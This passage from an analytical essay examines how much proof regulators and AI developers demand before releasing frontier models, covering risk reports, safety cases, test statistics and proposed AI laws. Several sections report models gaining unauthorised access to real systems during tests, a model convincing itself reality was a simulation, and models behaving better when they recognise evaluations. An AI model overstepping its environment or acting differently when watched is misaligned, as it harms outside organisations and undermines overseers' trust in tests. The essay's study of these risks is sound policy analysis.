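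METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

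Outside reviewers can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that a staff survey behind the argument was too small, had answer options that were too coarse, and counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

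METR (2026) took a similar view of the separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak, and it gave some weight to the weeks of public use without a major incident. Such experience is useful, but a developer cannot have it before release.

An outsider can make such reports less dependent on their authors by examining several companies at once. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

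### When Anthropic could not rule a danger out

Anthropic treated missing evidence more strictly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4, which had produced a large gain in its small uplift trial. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it added the safeguards anyway, including filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security against model theft.

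Anthropic required itself to prove that the model was safe enough to go without the safeguards, so missing evidence counted against the company, as it did under the FDA's 2008 diabetes guidance.

Precautions were easier to take against weapons than they would be against misalignment. Anthropic had filters ready, and if they proved unnecessary, the main harm would be some blocked questions about harmless biology. It has no comparable filter for a kind of misalignment that nobody has found. If the company had rejected its own argument in August 2026, its main options would have been to monitor the models more closely or use them less.

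Anthropic's policy also no longer sets a fixed consequence for missing evidence. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, objects that the third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, which is valuable when the science is changing quickly.

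Even a clear decision depends on how well a company carries it out. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Commissioner Jaczko had a similar worry about Oyster Creek.

### How a safety case works

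In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a more disciplined form already used in other dangerous industries. A safety case has four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, and the objectives state what "safe enough" means. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports each step. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

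Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and supports this with evaluations, reports from external red teams and a forecast of how much the model might improve with better prompts and tools. The case allows for a year of such improvement, after which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not suggest that a real case built this way would be sound.

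Under their method, a developer would have to show that its model scored below a limit in its own safety policy and also justify that limit. The objectors at Oyster Creek could not make AmerGen provide that kind of justification.

Anthropic's August report has most of these parts, but "low" does not work well as an objective because two people can agree that a risk is low and still disagree about whether it is low enough. The bank agencies left the same kind of gap when they refused to put a number on "likely".

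### The safety engineers' critique

British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers use the term but have adopted little of the method. They object mainly to developers writing the case after the model is finished, when they want to release it. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds into them are only one step. An AI developer that only tests a finished model is claiming it is safe because nobody has found a problem.

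Feakins and colleagues want developers to list the hazards before training begins, change the design to reduce them, and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the model. For example, a developer worried about weapons could change what the model learns during training. They also criticise a published template that supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. They call a badly made safety case "paper safety", a document used to approve what the developer had already decided to do.

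Some of the earlier work already answers part of this criticism. Buhl and colleagues noted that developers in some industries write a safety case before they build anything and then keep revising it, and they used release decisions merely as their main example. Anthropic's August report also covers how the company used its models internally, trained them and monitored them during training.

A harder problem is that AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about how a design choice will affect the finished product. An engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker fan blade will be, but an AI developer who removes virology papers from the training data must test the finished model to learn what difference that made. Starting earlier would help developers notice hazards, though most of the evidence would still come from tests at the end.

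The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects for a different reason. He says that arguing for safety distorts developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. But Greenblatt's worry is reasonable when whoever argues that a model is safe also wants to release it, and a reviewer who tries to prove the model unsafe would be a useful check.

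### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Developers often want to draw a reassuring conclusion from tests in which nothing went wrong. The calculation is the same as for the 59 valves. For 10,000 independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which is the value of p at which (1 − p)^10,000 equals 5%.

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. The table applies such limits to a model that people use a million times a day.

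| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | One about every three years |

The true number of failures could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out as many as 300 a day with 95% confidence. One failure in the 10,000 tests would have raised the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000, or 470 a day.

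Whether 300 failures a day is tolerable depends on the failure. A wrong date in a summary is a nuisance, but 300 agents a day deleting customers' files would be a serious problem. For catastrophic failures, counting failures in tests is impractical. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows one disaster in ten million years. If a single failure could cause the disaster, a developer relying on tests alone would need to run about 11 quadrillion tests without a failure.

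Safeguards can reduce the number of cases that go unnoticed. Suppose a model used a million times a day misbehaves in 3 of every 10,000 uses, and a monitor misses 3 in 10,000 of those cases. If the failures are independent, unnoticed misbehaviour falls from 300 cases a day to about one every 11 days. The improvement is smaller if the requests that make the model misbehave also tend to make the monitor fail, and only testing the two together can show how much smaller.

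### Whether the tests resemble real use

The limit of 3 in 10,000 holds only if the tests are a random sample of what the model will be asked to do. Suppose 1% of real uses are long, unsupervised tasks, the tests include none of these, and the model fails at one in 20 of them. At a million uses a day, that makes 500 failures a day, when the limit implies at most 300. Running more of the same tests would not reveal these failures.

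Test results can differ widely when conditions change, as events in 2026 showed. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a hacking exercise in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards used on the released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. Because the rate comes from one exercise without safeguards, it is weak evidence about ordinary use, and a clean result on office tasks would be equally weak evidence about this exercise.

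Anthropic published its risk report ten days after AISI's account, before it had reviewed the transcripts. Its own assessment of them followed in October.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during the company's own tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, the company started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

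Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident from January, which the company discovered in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The larger search is reassuring, but an incident that went unnoticed for seven months weakens a risk argument that depends on catching problems in time. Anthropic's monitoring of everyday internal work may be better than its checks on test records, but the company would have to show that separately.

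### Whether the model behaves the same when tested

The 10,000 tests are also weak evidence if the model recognises them and behaves better as a result. If it recognises 90% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, only the other 1,000 provide information, so the limit rises to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the tests set no limit.

Models sometimes recognise tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of one set of transcripts. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The share of transcripts with such remarks is only a minimum estimate of how often the model recognises tests, because it may recognise one without mentioning it.

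The 2026 incidents involved the opposite mistake, in which a model took the real world for a test. The letter from the Office of Rep. Casar quotes Anthropic's account of a case in which Mythos 5 was considering whether to publish a software package. The model worked out that publishing it would be a real attack if the environment was real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". More realistic tests are therefore only part of the answer, because a model that behaves acceptably only when it believes the consequences are real becomes dangerous whenever it mistakes reality for a test.

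Tests of ability have a related weakness, because testers may not draw out everything a model can do. If a model can solve a problem in 2% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, and the model will seem incapable. With 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. Better tools or more practice with the model can also reveal abilities that a test missed. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes an allowance for a year's improvement, which is meant to cover this, but somebody has to estimate how large it should be.

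A score may also fail to measure what matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the results of Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers: Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2 clearly did better on the test, but a safety argument based on that result would also have to show how much faster research goes at a given score and which score marks the point of danger. METR and Anthropic could study much of the same evidence and still disagree about whether the models might have crossed the early-warning threshold.

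### Could such a report give reasonable assurance?

An NRC-style board could probably find from the August report and METR's reviews that the risk from the July models was more likely than not low. That level of proof was enough at Oyster Creek because the requirement at issue had a margin built in. Anthropic's conclusion isn't based on such a requirement, so a board that was only 51% sure the risk of catastrophe was low would have little reason to feel assured.

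The board would also want to see the evidence redacted from Anthropic's public report. A regulator could read the unredacted version in private, but outside experts could challenge only the parts they had seen. Anthropic included Claude's review of the company's misalignment argument. That review may have caught mistakes, but it could hardly count as independent.

Narrower claims are more promising because inspectors can check them directly. For example, a developer could give reasonable assurance that its test networks have no route to the internet, that its filters run on all the traffic they should cover, or that it repeats its tests after retraining a model. The contractor exchanges and the misconfigured tests were ordinary failures of this kind, and routine inspections might have found them sooner.

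The claim about covert capabilities would still need something like the experiments that reactor engineers use to validate a computer code. A developer could have one team train hidden faults into some models and ask a second team to find them without being told which models had them. If the second team found 45 of 50, the developer could say with 95% confidence that its checks catch at least about 80% of faults like these. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models are a step toward this. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and a board would need evidence that the two are alike before it relied on the 80% figure.

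## Proposals to carry the standards over to AI

A board would need legal power to demand such evidence, and someone would have to decide what happens when a developer cannot provide it. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed at a Senate hearing that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability and that models have to pass specific tests before release. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards, requirements that developers register with the government and report to it, and a way to enforce compliance. Most proposals since then have borrowed from drug approval or bank supervision.

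### Testing plus a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product before going further, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. Both parts are necessary, because companies that only have to report their results still make the decision themselves, and a regulator with a veto but no test results has little to base a decision on. Under this system, a company runs more tests than it would for its own purposes because it has to persuade a cautious agency. If it expects to submit another product later, it also has a reason to be honest about this one.

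This works for drugs because the FDA regulates a particular molecule, made by a known company, in trials the agency can follow. Its reviewers know from long experience to look for liver damage, and they know how to measure it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions.

One difficulty is defining the product, because developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and each change can alter the risk. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. Deciding when to require approval is also harder than it is for drugs. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, so the regulator might need to approve training as well as release.

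Other proposals address the product problem. The campaign group ControlAI wants a separate licence for applications built on an approved model, granted automatically if the application does not make the model significantly more capable. That would spare most applications a full review, but someone would have to measure the change in capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The law would then not need to define when a model becomes a new one, though the regulator would still need some way to tell whether a company's models were dangerous.

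A deeper problem is that regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of the harms they have thought of, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But they also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rule.

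The risks can also spread across borders. If the United States refused to approve a model, a developer in another country could release a similar one, so governments would need shared minimum rules more for AI than they do for drugs. Enforcement could also be weak within the United States. Companies made 85 commitments to further study drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26. An AI regulator would have one advantage because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide.

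Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk, but they do not think either is permanent. The 1906 drug law let the government remove drugs from sale but gave it no veto over most new ones. Congress added a safety review in 1938 and the effectiveness requirement in 1962, while pharmacology and statistics were improving. An AI agency could similarly begin with registration and incident reports, then gain a veto once the tests were good enough.

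The weakness of this plan, as they acknowledge, is that the worst harms may be hard to recover from. Congress passed the 1938 law after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. It could learn from a disaster of that size, but a much larger one might leave little opportunity to apply the lesson.

### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes in detail how approval might work. It takes most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, and applies it to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer would need the regulator's agreement to move from one phase to the next.

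| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reports how much computing power it plans to use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | Describes the model and its security, and predicts its abilities at several points in training | Whether training may start |
| Training | Compares the partly trained model with the predictions and plans the final experiments | Whether to pause training, and what the finished model must satisfy |
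| Showing compliance | Runs the experiments and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether to allow release, and on what conditions |
| After release | Keeps testing the model and follows safety instructions | Whether to order a recall |

The predictions are a good idea. Engineers at the Idaho test reactor also recorded their predictions before they staged an accident, so they could compare them with the results and see how far to trust their computer codes. A developer whose forecasts kept failing would have to revise them, and the regulator could stop the training.

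During training, the regulator and the developer write a list of requirements called the certification basis. Each requirement should be specific and have a reliable test. FAA rules, for example, require an aircraft's emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The list should also be comprehensive enough that a model meeting all of it is ready for release.

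A long list of requirements needs very accurate tests. If a model meets all of 100 requirements, and each test wrongly fails a good model 1% of the time, the model has about a 63% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the errors are independent. The regulator could allow repeat attempts, but that would also help dangerous models. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, three attempts raise the model's chance of passing at least once to about 14%. The regulator would need to fix the number of attempts in advance, as reactor companies must when they choose 59 runs.

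The developer carries the burden of proof throughout. It runs the experiments and makes the argument, while the regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments without saying beforehand which ones. If the developer cannot show that the model meets a requirement, it can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat much of the testing, or ask for a narrower release. For example, a developer that could not rule out misuse by the public might get permission to serve only a few vetted customers.

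Aviation also shows the risk of relying on evidence the applicant produces. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA over the 737 MAX. An AI developer could cheat by submitting one model for testing and releasing another, a problem that *Certified Safe* treats as unsolved.

*Certified Safe* also acknowledges gaps in the science. The FAA allows a commercial space launch only if the expected number of casualties is at most 0.0001, and nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. The list of requirements may also be incomplete, which is an even greater threat to the scheme. The FAA requires a way for flight attendants to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated because someone thought of that danger, but a list for AI could miss dangers that nobody has thought of. The paper therefore suggests that early lists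 may need to rely more on general principles. A regulator applying general principles would have to judge whether the developer's whole argument was good enough, which is closer to reasonable assurance than to the FDA's substantial evidence.

### Whether a requirement can produce the science

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues against waiting for better tests before setting a standard for AI, because drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until an agency made approval depend on it. The research they then paid for also benefited doctors, patients and other companies. The poor results of the post-1962 review of older drugs support this argument.

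Carpenter and Ezell write that the FDA influenced how companies ran trials but also relied on methods that others developed, especially cancer researchers. A legal requirement is therefore most likely to produce evidence when scientists already know roughly how to get it. Such a requirement could get AI developers to pay for larger uplift trials and more searches for deliberately planted faults. It would produce less evidence about hidden misalignment, because nobody yet knows what experiment would rule that out.

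The AI Now Institute also wants developers to prove that their products work. The FDA can accept a drug's side effects because it knows the drug's benefits, whereas AI policymakers have concentrated on harms and often assumed the benefits. Requiring proof of effectiveness would be most practical for products with a stated purpose. Such a rule would reveal results like those of the university trial, in which an AI tutor lowered students' grades, before schools bought the product.

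A general-purpose model has no such label, and its maker cannot list everything people will do with it. The AI Now Institute accepts that drug-style approval fits these models poorly and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. For the underlying models, it suggests looking at financial regulation instead.

### Supervision before the science is settled

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes something close to bank supervision. The law would forbid developers to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision, though they would not have to prove the model safe first. Supervisors would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results, and could ask for more information, interview staff and attend internal meetings.

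At first, they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also see unannounced models that a company used internally.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on this proposal, describes in more detail what supervisors would examine. They would start with how the company manages risk, as the Federal Reserve does with banks, and look more closely if something seemed wrong, where they might, for example, try to repeat a surprising evaluation. They should be able to see any evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, including records of the model's reasoning and versions of the model that do not refuse requests.

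In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank groups. The essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so the same staffing would take 45 to 120 people. That is a small number for a government agency, but AI companies pay far more for the skills these people would need.

Advocates favor supervision because it can begin before anyone agrees on what counts as safe. An approval agency needs some idea of the standard to apply before it can decide its first case, whereas a supervisor can start by asking questions and change its demands as it learns. The essay points out that finance and nuclear power have agreed measures of risk, such as how often engineers expect a reactor core to be damaged, while AI has none. It considers this a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules.

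This is a good argument for starting supervision early, but it does not explain how a supervisor would show the company, and possibly a court, that a model was too dangerous to release. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access, evidence and legal authority, but still acted too late. An AI supervisor would face further obstacles because the industry has no settled idea of prudent practice and the bank standard does not count harm to the public.

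Wills would address this by giving supervisors a lot of discretion, but acknowledges that they might act arbitrarily or become too friendly with the companies, and that hackers would want the information they held. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the proposal, therefore recommends that governments use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify the discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

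The last condition is the most doubtful for AI. Regulators always know less than the companies they oversee, but Howell (2024) points out in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that AI developers are still discovering what their own systems can do, so a company's files may not contain what a supervisor needs to know. Supervisors could, however, compare results across companies, which no developer can easily do alone.

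### The objection to "proven safe"

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, like an FDA drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds that the phrase is meaningless until someone explains what safety means, who defines it and how long the proof would take.

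Even the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits instead of demanding absolute safety. An AI law that required proof of safety without saying how much risk was acceptable would be stricter than drug law, and if nobody knew how to supply the proof, it would amount to a ban.

The critics' other main argument is that delays can cause deaths. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and the critics cite estimates of thousands of deaths a year from delays to drugs of this kind. Officials are blamed when an approved drug hurts someone, but rarely when people die waiting for a drug that works. With AI, a delay could hold back better diagnoses, new medicines and stronger computer security all at once.

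They add that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the figure for drugs covers everything from discovery to approval. *Certified Safe* puts the FDA's final review at 6 to 10 months, and its scheme saves time by planning the tests while the model trains. But even six months would be a large part of a model's useful life.

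The critics also expect approval to favour big companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, and argue that it might violate the First Amendment because AI models produce speech. They prefer voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. That could work well for harms that start small and are easy to notice, such as a new kind of fraud, but it offers much less protection against harms that are irreversible by the time anyone sees them.

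### The danger of waiting for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in February 2025, warns of the opposite danger, that governments will do nothing until the evidence is strong. It quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems. It also quotes an article by 17 researchers, who say that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies.

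*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that waiting for more evidence is a problem because the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. That history is a reason to look at who is asking for more evidence now, but it does not show that they are wrong to ask.

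The paper usefully separates two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules restrict what a company may do, for example by forbidding it to release a model. Process rules require a company to investigate, keep records and report. Poor understanding of the risks can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing evidence.

The paper lists 15 such measures, including registering models, paying for independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Without them, companies have a reason not to look for problems. Lawyers sometimes advise engineers not to put a danger in writing, since an opposing lawyer could later use it in court. One measure would counter this by letting courts compare a developer's safety records with its competitors', so that a company with sparse records would look worse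 than one that had investigated properly.

The paper calls the cost of registration practically negligible, which is fair for a form that a few large companies fill in. Independent risk assessments would cost more. Under process rules, a developer could document a serious danger, file the report on time and still release the model.

### Who should bear the cost of ignorance

Both sides accept that nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences until that is known. The table compares four of the proposals on the five questions.

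| | Staged approval (*Certified Safe*) | Supervision (Wills) | Process rules (*Pitfalls*) | No pre-approval (the critics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | The model meets every agreed requirement | Nothing at first; a serious risk before stronger action | The developer has investigated and reported | A concrete threat |
| Who must show it? | The developer | The supervisor, using information the developer must provide | The developer | The government |
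| What evidence counts? | Agreed experiments, with arguments | Anything inside the company | Required reports and records | Not specified |
| How sure must the decision-maker be? | Overwhelmingly confident | Left to the supervisor's judgment | No finding about danger needed | Not specified |
| What if the evidence is missing? | No release, or a narrower one | Release continues while the supervisor investigates | Missing reports break the law, but release need not stop | Release continues |

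Approval places the burden on the developer and on everyone who would have benefited from the model. The other three leave more of the burden on the people a dangerous model might harm, who may never have used it.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how much harm the feared catastrophe would do and how much the review lowers its chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would be worth $10 billion a month more to society than the models already available, and that a review takes three months, so the delay costs $30 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the review is worth the delay only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than three percentage points. A review that caught half of all dangerous models would do that only if the chance without a review was above 6%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, that 6% threshold falls to 0.06%.

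Someone who puts the chance at 1% would therefore oppose the review in the first case and support it in the second. No existing evaluation can determine whether 1% is right, or how bad the catastrophe would be. The calculation also leaves out what regulators would learn from the review about testing later models, which the AI Now Institute would count as one of its main benefits.

A practical argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the models, the records and the staff, so they can usually produce evidence more cheaply than anyone else. This is persuasive when the evidence can be obtained, as it can for how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. It is weaker for hidden misalignment, where spending more money might not produce an answer. Without an answer, every model would fail if developers carried the burden and pass if the government did.

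## The standards written into AI bills, from SB 1047 to the federal bills of 2026

In 2024, California's legislature tried to put the burden of proof on developers. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The developer would have had to write a safety protocol with enough testing to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

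That told developers only what "reasonable assurance" did not mean. The NRC has also refused to put a number on reasonable assurance, but AmerGen knew that its steel shell needed a safety factor of 2.0. No such figure existed for SB 1047. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance after the bill passed.

### Whether anyone could give the assurance

Critics said that no developer could meet the standard, because no company can promise what other people will do with its model. Users can type any request into a general-purpose model, and if the developer publishes the trained model for download, strangers can retrain it.

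This objection is weaker than the critics thought, because the bill did not require a promise. A narrower version is harder to answer. Suppose a developer had relied on a trial like Active Site's, in which few novices succeeded with or without AI, but the data were consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate. Officials might have disagreed about whether that was reasonable assurance or too little data, and nothing in the bill would have settled the disagreement.

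Anthropic (2024) objected to the timing of enforcement in a July letter to the committee considering the bill, because the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". It thought such enforcement might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but AI safety was still a subject of original research. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that if officials wrote standards too early, companies might have to spend time on precautions that did not work.

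Anthropic proposed that each company publish a protocol and decide for itself what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable.

This approach uses what developers know about their own models and doesn't need a new agency. Anthropic also thought it would appeal to companies that doubted the risks, since they could skip the precautions "at their own peril". But most of the risk would fall on other people, and a company can pay damages only up to what it is worth. Anthropic itself wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

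### From assurance to care

On 15 August 2024, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, the law on compensating people for injuries.

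Reasonable assurance is about how confident someone can be that the model will not cause a critical harm, while reasonable care is about whether the developer was as careful as a reasonable person would have been. A developer could meet one standard and fail the other. If it released a weak model without testing it, outsiders might be confident that the model was harmless, but the developer would still have been careless. Another developer that ran every test experts recommend and added strong safeguards might have taken reasonable care, but it could not give reasonable assurance if it was still unsure whether the model could help a terrorist.

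Courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a $20 million test would catch a fault that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The test would prevent $10 million in expected damage, so a court might excuse a developer that skipped it. If the chance were 5%, the test would prevent $50 million in expected damage, and skipping it would look careless. In both cases, the court would judge the decision to skip the test and would not need to find that the remaining risk was low.

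Of the three older standards, the one for banks, safety and soundness, is closest to reasonable care, since an unsafe practice is also a kind of imprudent conduct. Reasonable care fits AI better in one respect, because it counts harm to other people and not just to the company. It can also require more than an industry normally does. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise hold a frontier developer liable for not running a test, even if none of its competitors runs it either.

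The change would have affected the purpose of evaluations. Under reasonable assurance, the results had to support the conclusion that the model was safe enough. Under reasonable care, a court would have considered whether the developer investigated the risks and how good its protocol was, both factors listed in the August amendments. An inconclusive test could have counted in the developer's favour if it was the best available and the developer responded sensibly to the uncertainty.

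Wiener also accepted much of Anthropic's advice on enforcement. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and let the state seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. A court could still order a developer to stop something that threatened irreparable injury. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain.

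Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require instead

After the veto, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed while the next bills were still pending. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. New York's legislature had first voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul omitted the ban.

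Both laws require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The developers must follow their frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A developer that violates its framework or makes false statements about it can be fined.

Both laws require the developer to show that it did what it said it would do, but neither requires anyone to find that a model is safe. This is closer to an auditor's assurance about a company's accounts than to the NRC's assurance about a reactor. The developer also chooses its own evaluations and limits, even if nobody has shown that the limits are safe. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to matter well beyond its borders.

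According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states' definitions of catastrophe also require the deaths, serious injuries or property damage to arise from a single incident. If a model helped thousands of criminals steal a little from each of their victims, the losses could total more than $1 billion and still fall outside the definitions.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The first government decision to keep a frontier model from American users relied on an export law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw it and Claude Mythos 5. Both models returned on 1 July.

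The office of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman who has co-sponsored a bill to require shutdown switches for AI, attributes the order to the models' hacking abilities, which it says were so advanced that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". The law was an awkward fit because export law is meant to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, while the worry about these models was what anyone could do with them.

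The government had some good reasons to act quickly. Hacking ability is one of the easier dangers to test for, and an attacker with a new tool can do a lot of damage in a few days. Anthropic ran the models on its own service, so it could withdraw them, which would have been impossible if people had downloaded them. The interruption lasted 19 days, which is short compared with any formal hearing.

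But the government has published no standard that the models failed in June or met in July, so the five questions have few public answers. Outsiders can't tell which ability was too dangerous, what evidence the department relied on, how sure it had to be, or whether Anthropic got the models back on the market with new test results, stronger safeguards or a better argument. The only clear answer is that the models stayed off the market in the meantime.

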